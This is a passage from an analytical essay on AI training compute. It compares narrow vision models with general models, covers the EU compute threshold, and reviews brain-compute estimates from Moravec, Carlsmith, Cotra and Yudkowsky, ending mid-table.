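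The 2020 prices are probably too high for the newest models, because chips now do more arithmetic per dollar. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", compared with $110 million in the table. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that spending on large training runs grows 2.4-fold a year.

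There are no public estimates of the training compute used for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading model released a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation from the trend, not an estimate for any particular model.

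Training a narrow system can take a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero can only play Go, yet GPT-3 took just 1.5 times as much compute to train, according to an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so its developers could keep generating new games for as long as they were willing to pay for chips. An object detector can't generate its own training data this way.

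The known systems trained with the most compute are all fairly broad. Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP consists of language models, many of which also take in images, and a few video generators, including Veo 3. Epoch AI also looked for image generators, biology models and game-playing programs at that scale and found none. Developers seem to have had little reason to use that much compute on a single task.

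### The falling price of a fixed skill

The 2012 network with the cat unit took three days to train on 1,000 machines. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of the same size on three machines in a couple of days (*Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems*). Their machines used graphics processors, so most of the saving came from better-suited hardware rather than less arithmetic.

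In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured the arithmetic separately. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which meant having the correct label among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of pictures. They trained newer designs until each reached that target, then multiplied the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures processed in training.

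By 2019, the required compute had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several improvements, including residual connections.

The 44-fold figure depends somewhat on how long AlexNet trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold, and the halving time would have been only a month or two longer. The training schedule of the newer networks matters more, because smoothing it often improved their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Hernandez and Brown smoothed it because the original schedules suited long training runs, and many networks reached the target only when the schedule lowered the size of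 each training step. Some of the measured progress therefore depends on how carefully researchers tune the training for an old target.

Over the same seven years, the usual rate of improvement in chips would also have cut the price of a given amount of arithmetic 11-fold. Together, the two savings would cut the cost of training a model to AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of about 480.

Training costs can fall faster when people compete to lower them. In the DAWNBench competition, entrants tried to reach 92.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, with five guesses per image, for as little money as possible. According to Hernandez and Brown, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. Cheaper cloud computing, fuller use of the chips and better designs all contributed.

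Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. That range includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two results don't conflict, but neither gives the rate very precisely.

Developers have mostly used these savings to train better networks. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of important vision systems doubled every 6 months between 2009 and 2022, not much slower than that of language systems, which doubled every 4.8 months. The compute needed to train the best networks kept rising even as the compute needed to reach a given level of skill fell.

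### The rising price of a better score

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that this second trend could not last. They began with a theoretical minimum for training compute. In the networks they consider, the number of parameters has to grow with the number of training examples, n. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as fast as n². According to statistical theory, the typical error of an estimate falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples and at least 16 times the compute.

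The compute needed in practice looked far higher. Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers and compared each network's error with its compute, where the paper reported enough to calculate it. On ImageNet, compute, measured as the operations in one pass through the network, grew with about the ninth power of performance. Halving the error would therefore take 2⁹, or about 500, times as much compute. For object detection on COCO, they had to estimate compute from the hardware and training time. It grew with around the 50th power of performance, so halving the error would take about 10¹⁵ times as much.

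Thompson and colleagues extended these trends to round-number targets. ImageNet error stood at 11.5 percent, and reaching 5 percent would take about 10²⁸ FLOP and $100 billion. Cutting COCO error from 46.7 to 30 percent would take about 10³² FLOP and $10¹⁵, roughly ten times the annual output of the world economy. They wanted to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anybody to pay these amounts.

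These were the more optimistic projections. A curve in which compute grows exponentially with performance fitted the data about equally well and put the cost of reaching the ImageNet target at $10¹⁹. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, so neither is much use as a price forecast.

Later results allow a partial check of the projections. Zhai and colleagues' largest classifier reached an ImageNet error of 9.55 percent in 2021. The more optimistic projection implies that this would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the network used about 6 × 10²², roughly 20 times less. The miss is not dramatic, because the published projections are rounded to powers of ten and count the full capacity of the hardware.

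The projection for object detection was much less accurate. An error of 46.7 percent corresponds to an AP of 53.3. The enlarged Swin Transformer, also from 2021, reached 63.1 AP, an error of 36.9 percent. On Thompson and colleagues' curve, this would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. A network with 3 billion parameters and 70 million training images can't have used anything close to that. The curve probably reflected the detectors of the time, which used more and more hardware for small gains. Transformers and much larger training sets then greatly reduced the compute needed for further gains.

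The performance targets have held up better than the cost estimates. DINOv3's detector reached about 66 AP in 2025, still short of the 70 that an error of 30 percent requires. A leading ImageNet classifier used for comparison that year had an error of 9.1 percent, nearly double the 5 percent target. Some of that error comes from wrong labels in the test, which more compute can't fix. Thompson and colleagues were right that enlarging the networks of 2020 would be a very expensive way to improve them, but they gave too little weight to how quickly researchers would find better ways.

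### General models as object detectors

A company with access to a general model might hope to use it instead of training a detector. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested general models from several companies on the same tasks as specialised vision networks, including object detection on about 1,700 COCO images. These images contained no more than one object of each class, to keep the test simple.

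Most of the general models were bad at giving the coordinates of a box directly, so the researchers broke the job into questions the models could answer in words:

1. The model lists the objects in the picture.
2. For each object, a program divides the picture into a grid of nine parts and asks the model which parts contain some of the object.
3. The program discards the empty parts and repeats the process on what is left, switching to a finer grid near the edges.

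This raised GPT-4o's AP from 17.7 to 60.6 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. But the grid limits how exact a box can be, so Ramachandran and colleagues put the specialists' boxes through the same procedure and calculated the score for a model that answered every question perfectly.

| Model | AP with its own boxes | AP with the grid procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR (specialist) | 80.2 | 51.5 |
| DETR (specialist) | 58.7 | 39.4 |
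| Perfect answers | – | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 31.9 |
| o4-mini | – | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 19.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | 12.8 |

With the grid applied to all three models, GPT-4o scores 31.9, which is 20 points behind Co-DETR and 7 or 8 behind DETR, a 2020 detector with only 41 million parameters. Co-DETR's higher score of 80.2 was measured without the grid, which lowers it by almost 29 points. GPT-4o fell short of DETR despite general training that Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

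GPT-4o scored 18 points below perfect answers. If it had kept its own list of objects but chosen every part of the grid correctly, it would have scored 41.6, so it lost about 9 of those points through the list and about 10 in finding the objects' edges (the figures are rounded). Models that write out their reasoning did not do much better. On a smaller set of 200 images, o3 scored 38.6 and GPT-4o 38.2. The reasoning models had a clearer advantage on depth and the angles of surfaces.

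Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the flagship models of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's box tracks in the Perception Test competition and Vision Banana's wins over SAM 3 suggest the gap has narrowed. But neither result includes a COCO box AP, so it is hard to tell how far general models still trail the best detectors on the standard test.

The systems differ even more in cost of use than in accuracy. Running GPT-4o on the 1,700 images cost Ramachandran and colleagues $186, or about 11 cents per image. At that price, an hour of video at 30 frames per second would cost nearly $12,000. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per frame, so it could process the same video in 54 minutes on a single chip, which might cost a few dollars to rent. The comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since the researchers designed the grid procedure for measurement and do not recommend it for practical use. Gemini 2.0 Flash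 did the same job less accurately for about 1 cent per image.

### The break-even point between narrow and general

GPT-4's training compute would be enough to train

2.1 × 10²⁵ / (5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 42 million

The compute used to train the general model is enough to train about 42 million AlexNets, or almost 2 billion networks of the same accuracy with the methods of 2019. This does not show that a general model has to do 42 million tasks before it takes less compute than separate narrow models.

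The ratio compares amounts of arithmetic, not numbers of tasks. Training AlexNet 42 million times on the same pictures would produce 42 million networks that all do the same job. Giving each one a different job would take 42 million sets of labelled examples, and the resulting picture classifiers still couldn't translate a letter or fix a program.

A fairer comparison includes labelling and use. Suppose that a general model costs G to train and that each narrow network costs S to train and L in labels. Each task involves n pictures, and the general model costs d more per picture than a narrow one. The general model breaks even when the number of tasks k reaches

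k = G / (S + L − n · d).

The denominator is the amount the general model saves on each task. It equals the cost of labelling data and training a narrow model, minus the extra cost of running the general model on all the task's images.

At the 2020 chip price, GPT-4 gives a G of about $60 million, while S is a dollar or two. Labels cost far more than that. In SAM 3's labelling loop, a person needed 23 seconds for each image and phrase, so 10,000 labelled images would take about 64 hours. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, L is roughly $1,000. If the narrow networks are hardly ever used, the general model breaks even at

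60,000,000 / 1,000 = 60,000 tasks.

Counting labelling costs alone cuts the number of tasks needed to recover the general model's training cost from 42 million to 60,000, but the cost of using the model raises it again. If d is 1 cent, about what Gemini 2.0 Flash cost per image, the general model saves only $500 per task at 50,000 images and needs 120,000 tasks. At 100,000 images per task, a number one camera can record in under an hour, it saves nothing and never recovers its training cost.

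Someone who rents a general model doesn't pay for its training, but renting is still cheaper only up to a certain number of pictures. If a detector costs $1,000 to make and the general model costs one cent more per picture to use, the detector is cheaper after 100,000 pictures. It clearly makes sense to train a detector for a security camera, where it would probably also be more accurate, but not for a few thousand holiday photographs.

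The break-even point will rise as general models get cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. If the extra cost per picture dropped to a tenth of a cent, the detector would need a million pictures, or about nine hours of video, to pay for itself. But general models also make detectors cheaper by speeding up labelling. People needed 90 seconds per label without SAM 3's labelling loop, and at that rate 10,000 labels would have cost $3,750. A sensible buyer with a lot of video might use a general model to label a few thousand frames and then train a small detector on them.

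### The European threshold for general models

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as documenting the training process. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, using training compute as a sign of generality. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or produce images or video from text.

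The second condition matters because the compute threshold alone would include some very narrow systems. AlphaGo Zero, which produces Go moves, used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and ViT-22B, which labels images, used almost 4 × 10²³. Both exceed the threshold but fail the second condition. GPT-3 used similar compute and meets both conditions.

A narrow model can meet both the compute and output conditions. A speech recogniser trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text, but it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines exempt such models because the legal definition requires a model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The exemption also covers large models that only play games or model the weather. Compute and type of output serve as a first test, but the final classification depends on what the model can do.

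The first test works reasonably well because few companies train narrow models of that size. Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10²³ FLOP by 2024, up from 11 in 2020, and the large majority were language models.

The test is weaker for small general models. Phi-3-mini used about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, a little under the threshold. The Commission allowed for this as well, since a model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough. Such cases are likely to become more common. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image classification, a model that took 10²³ FLOP to train in July 2025 would take 10²² by the end of 2029. Regulators would then have to examine what many of these models can do, because their training compute would fall below the threshold.

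## Estimating the cost of general intelligence from the cost of vision

The human brain is the one system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent, and part of it does much the same job as an object detector. If a program could match that part, its cost might show how much computing power the whole brain is worth. Carlsmith, who wrote his report for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, calls this the functional method. As a formula,

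C_brain = C_program / f,

where C_program is the speed the program needs, in FLOP/s, and f is the fraction of the brain that does the same work. If a program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and replaces 1 percent of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10¹² FLOP/s. This is the cost of running a brain. The cost of training one takes a further step.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and its job resembles the first stage of computer vision. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each fibre signals differences in brightness within one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion).

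Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at about 1,500 cubic centimetres, has 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 10⁹ instructions per second by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

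Scaling by volume instead of neuron count raised Moravec's estimate tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his first estimate, from the early 1970s, was 10¹², based on comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Even the neuron count is ambiguous. His 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain imply a ratio of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10¹². Excluding the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's neurons, raises the ratio to several thousand.

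In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used chess to support his estimate that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Kasparov played chess about as well as Deep Blue, and Moravec thought it plausible that a great player could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that share, and if the estimate had been 10¹⁵, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

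The functional method can fail badly, as arithmetic shows. Moravec estimated that people do general calculations at less than one instruction per second. Long multiplication uses much of the brain, so the method would put the whole brain's computing power at a few instructions per second. The method could only work for tasks that evolution has made the brain good at, and vision is one of the best candidates.

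### Newer models of the retina

Moravec's programs did only two of the retina's jobs. According to Carlsmith, the retina also anticipates motion, responds when an expected flash does not appear, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the retina, using two neural networks trained to predict the output of its ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The first, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells, or about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. The second, by Batty and colleagues, uses about 10⁵ FLOP every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assigns all of that to one cell because he is unsure how the network would scale. For a million cells, these figures give totals of about 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Moravec's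 estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second per cell.

The table scales all three figures up to the whole brain.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec (10⁹) | From Maheswaranathan (10¹³) | From Batty (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
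| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest. The choice of scaling accounts for a factor of 1,000 and the choice of program for a factor of 100,000, so the larger disagreement is about the retina, even though it was supposed to be well understood. Moravec used a retina weight of 0.02 grams and another source gives 0.4 grams, which is why the first row covers such a wide range.

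Carlsmith treats the high figures as only weak evidence, partly because the newer networks probably do more arithmetic than the job requires. The first one takes in 50 by 50 black-and-white pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a small image classifier, takes in 60 times as many numbers, detects edges and a great deal else, and needs only half as many FLOP/s when it processes ten pictures a second. Another reason is that the newer networks, unlike Moravec's programs, predict when individual cells fire, and reproducing a machine's parts can take far more computation than doing its job. For example, allowing one FLOP for each of a computer chip's 20 billion transistors at each of a billion clock ticks per second gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip Carlsmith describes can do only about 10¹⁴.

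### The visual cortex

An object detector has more in common with the visual cortex than with the retina. Carlsmith bases this version of the estimate on EfficientNet-B2, whose five best guesses include the right label for about 95 percent of ImageNet pictures, roughly matching a careful person. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

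The visual cortex does much more than name objects, so we can't simply divide this by its share of the brain. In mice, activity in V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, also varies with the animal's movements and with its estimate of where it is in a maze. Researchers recorded from 307 V1 cells in monkeys. The picture on display explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of the cells, and in those it explained 28 percent on average. A network trained to classify pictures could predict about half of that. One rough guess at how much of V1's activity an image classifier accounts for is therefore ½ × 0.28 × ½, or 7 percent.

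Carlsmith's version of the formula therefore has two more unknowns:

C_brain = 10¹⁰ · g / (v · s).

Here v is the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons, which he puts at 1 to 10 percent; s is the share of the visual cortex's capacity used to classify images; and g is how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person. He tried three sets of values.

| Estimate | s | v · s | g | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
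|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

A g of 10 allows for the eye's higher resolution. A g of 100 allows for the extra computation of a larger classifier that copes better with unusual pictures, such as those in ObjectNet. The 1,000 is a guess, and Carlsmith admits that nearly all these numbers are made up. He also doubts that s has a true value at all, and compares looking for one to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. So even a millionth, which may seem safely low, might not be a meaningful estimate.

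EfficientDet-D7, an efficient detector that was close to the best when Carlsmith wrote, takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image, 300 times as much as the classifier EfficientNet-B2. If the estimate started from this detector instead and nothing else changed, the range would become 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But a detector also finds where things are, so it replaces more of what the visual cortex does. That would raise s and lower the estimate by an unknown amount.

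Carlsmith puts less weight on the functional method than on his main approach, the mechanistic method, because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing, the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and nobody knows how many FLOP/s it would take to do either one's job completely. The mechanistic method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This method has its own problems, including the risk of counting low-level operations that a computer wouldn't need to reproduce to get the same output. The visual-cortex estimates fall in much the same range, which Carlsmith takes as weak evidence that the range isn't far too low.

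### An estimate from CoAtNet-7

The forum post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes bolder assumptions and also tries to estimate training. It treats CoAtNet-7, a classifier with 2.5 billion parameters, as equal to the whole of V1. CoAtNet-7 takes 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image, and V1 has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or one in 307. At ten images a second, the whole brain comes to

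307 × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This is inside Carlsmith's middle range, but the agreement means little because two different pairs of guesses happen to give a similar ratio. CoAtNet-7 needs 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. The post offsets this difference by assuming that the network does all of V1's work, while Carlsmith assumes that a classifier does only a small part of the visual cortex's work.

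Training CoAtNet-7 took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Scaling this up in the same way gives

307 × 2 × 10²³ ≈ 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The post divides the total by 18 years of growing up, or 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, and reports 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Its inputs actually give 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about twice as much. This factor of two is trivial compared with the other uncertainties, but it affects any comparison with real training runs. The post's two estimates of training compute also differ. Running a brain at 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 18 years takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirteenth of the total from scaling up CoAtNet-7's training.

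The post's author doubts the comparison and considered not publishing it. CoAtNet-7 processes still images of 512 by 512 pixels, about a quarter of a million in total, while the eye has 120 million rods, the cells that work in dim light. The visual system also builds a steady picture from blurred glimpses, follows movement and keeps track of hidden objects, though areas beyond V1 may do some of this. The author concludes that the starting assumption, that a program does everything one brain region does, doesn't hold up. Speech recognition was no better a starting point, because programs still had trouble following one voice in a noisy room.

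### Whether the premises hold

The estimate is too low if the program does less than the part of the brain it is compared with, and this is fairly clearly true for vision. A classifier names objects but doesn't track them or guide a hand. The estimate could also be too high, because a trained network may do more arithmetic than it needs to. Engineers can often shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, so even a program that perfectly matched that part of the brain would give only an upper limit on the computation required.

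The method also assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per unit as the part the program replaces. If this were true, estimates based on different parts should give similar totals for the whole brain. Carlsmith collects three such estimates, though he hasn't vetted them. Drexler's figures for speech recognition imply about 10¹² FLOP/s, and his figures for translation imply 10¹³. An estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, based on locating the source of a sound, implies 10¹⁴. Estimates based on the visual cortex go up to 3 × 10¹⁷. Poor guesses about the size of each part may explain some of the spread, but these results don't support the assumption that computation per unit is uniform.

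The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement, shows how much the estimate depends on the unit used to scale it up. It contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but takes up only about 10 percent of its volume and uses less than 10 percent of its energy. Scaling up the CoAtNet-7 estimate by neurons gives 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, four fifths of which is for the cerebellum. Some of the few people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild intellectual impairment, or none. Carlsmith still wouldn't subtract it, because he wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, including calligraphy and surgery. An estimate for a machine that only has to reason and converse might reasonably leave it out.

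An estimate of the brain's computation based on the retina could be too low or too high. The retina has fewer feedback loops than the cortex and probably learns less, so the cortex may need more computation per neuron. But Moravec argued that evolution has packed unusually dense computation into the retina because vision is so important for survival.

Estimating the computation needed to train a system from the computation needed to run it requires another assumption, the ratio between the two. Training ResNet-152 took as much computation as using it to classify a billion images. Training CoAtNet-7 took as much as using it to classify nearly 80 billion images, and training GPT-3 took as much as using it to process about 900 billion tokens. Because the ratio varies by a factor of hundreds, the computation needed to run a brain is a poor guide to the computation needed to train a machine to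 do the same things. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the results into every robot.

A forecast based on these figures also assumes that a lack of computing power is what holds AI back. Moravec had good grounds for thinking so. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes how AI researchers moved to ever cheaper computers from 1960 to 1990, so the power available to one program stayed at about a million instructions per second. Once it reached 100 million in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and robots drove across the country. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, had believed that existing computers were fast enough and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

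Later events support both of them. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1980s estimate for a brain. Nobody had the methods or the data to turn that machine into a general intelligence. But transformers would have achieved far less without the computing power to train large ones.

### Brains and networks ranked by training compute

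Some forecasters compare whole animals with whole networks instead of scaling up. They estimate an animal's training compute by multiplying its number of synapses by the signals per synapse per second and by the time it takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses. At 100 signals per second for a million seconds, or about 12 days, its training compute comes to 10¹⁷ operations. The table combines such estimates for animals with the training compute of real networks.

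| Brain or network | Training compute | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Find food, avoid harm |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Fly, navigate, forage |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Label pictures |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | Hunt, escape, find its way |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Stalk, play, explore |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Use tools, plan |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10²³ | Play Go |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Do many tasks with text |
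| ViT-22B | 4 × 10²³ | Label pictures |
| Human by about age 30 | 10²⁵ | Almost anything on this list, and much else |

The forecasters conclude from rankings like this that more training compute allows greater ability, and that generality and high performance each require a lot of it, because a general system needs many specialised parts. The animals fit this fairly well, but the networks fit it much less well, since ViT-22B used 20 times as much compute as a raven and can't find food or use a tool to reach it. Defenders can answer that compute only limits what a system can do. That is more reasonable, but it doesn't show that a system with enough compute will be general.

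Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer may need ten times the resources of one designed for a single task, although it can switch tasks without being rebuilt. He meant computers that run any program, so the figure doesn't directly apply to networks that learn.

Critics of the ranking object most to the comparisons with animals. A program trained on videos of Minecraft, a game about mining and building, learned to make diamond tools with about 5 × 10²² FLOP, 25 times the cat's total. A cat could hardly do the same, but a trainer can teach a cat to respond to new commands, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for the Minecraft program. The fairest test might be to connect a cat's brain to the game and train the program in a simulated cat's body, but nobody has done either. One sceptic proposed a more practical test, training a network to recognise images as well as a cat's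 visual cortex does. The sceptic also predicted, with 60 percent confidence, that an AI that beat an animal in one area could not beat it in more than three areas as broad as vision.

The estimates for animals are also less certain than they look. They assume 100 signals per second, which is close to the fastest a typical neuron can fire, while Carlsmith's average is 0.1 to 1. At one signal per second, the estimate drops to 10¹⁵ for the bee and 2 × 10¹⁹ for the cat. The animals stay in the same order, but each falls far below networks it used to match. The estimates also leave out what animals inherit. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which means much of the relevant learning happened during its ancestors' evolution.

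### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to deal with training directly is by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation that also published Carlsmith's report. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, set out to forecast transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She warned that many of her numbers were still in flux. Her method has four steps:

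1. Estimate how large a network would have to be to match the brain.
2. Estimate how many examples it would take to train a network of that size.
3. Multiply to get the total training compute.
4. Work out when somebody could afford that much, given falling prices, rising budgets and better methods.

She made several versions of the estimate, called anchors. An important difference between them is how long the network must act before it can learn whether it did well. Suppose, for illustration, that a network of fixed size runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹² examples. If each example lasts a second, as it might for naming an object, training takes about 10²⁷ FLOP. If each lasts a week, training takes 6 × 10³² FLOP, and if each lasts a year, 3 × 10³⁴. An anchor based on evolution is larger still, at more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, because it counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals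 that came before people.

Cotra gave her anchors a combined weight of 90 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they were all much too low, according to a summary by Epoch AI. Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, checked Cotra's assumptions against actual progress. Cotra came close on how quickly companies would increase their spending and how quickly chips would get cheaper. Her largest error was about better training methods, which she expected to make compute about 30 percent more effective each year. The actual increase was about 200 percent, or a factor of 3. Over six years, the rate she expected compounds to a gain of about 5-fold, and the actual rate to about 730-fold. Effective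 compute, which combines the amount of compute with how well developers used it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

The mistake came from using vision to predict how much compute general intelligence would need. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can improve more easily at a narrow task with a clear test. Alexander draws the opposite lesson, because by 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy goal with few ways left to reduce the compute, while work on the best models still had plenty of room for improvement. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the rate for image classifiers would have been far too low.

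When the researcher John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was mostly sound, though he notes that the high and low anchors largely cancel out and that this may have been luck. His conclusion still seems too favorable a view of the anchors, because the new data test how fast compute and methods improved but can't show how much compute general intelligence requires until somebody builds it.

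### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary argument with Moravec and others, including Cotra's employer. He points out that Moravec predicted in his 1988 book that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would come with them. Computers that fast existed by then, but human-level AI did not.

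Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Graphs of chip prices show only the first. He thinks a skilled enough designer could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence each second, and some problems take far fewer operations when solved that way.

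He also compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, so we can't infer equal ability from equal power. He thinks the same is true of computation, and that people find the comparison based on computation more convincing only because they know less about how brains compute.

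The point about energy is a good objection to any estimate that treats equal FLOP as equal intelligence, but a less convincing reason to ignore compute altogether. Researchers have measured how error falls as training compute rises for many kinds of network, whereas the electricity bill depends mostly on the age of the chips. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's evolution anchor is stronger, because engineers don't find network designs through hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution.

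In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but defends a more modest use of the method. He argues that if people could build AGI by an expensive and inefficient route once compute became cheap enough, they would probably find a better route before then. The estimate would therefore work as a rough latest date for AGI. This use is sensible, provided the expensive route would work. Functional estimates don't establish that, because no program yet does everything done by the part of the brain it is compared with.

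Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050, partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach. According to Alexander, this hasn't happened, but Yudkowsky was broadly right that Cotra's dates were too late, because the existing approach improved faster than she had assumed.

### The estimates compared with actual models

Networks now exist across most of the range, so we can check the estimates against what those networks do. The table converts each brain estimate into a total over 18 years and gives the first system that clearly exceeded it, among systems whose training compute is known or publicly estimated.

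| Estimate | FLOP/s | Total over 18 years (FLOP) | First system above it |
|---|---|---|---|
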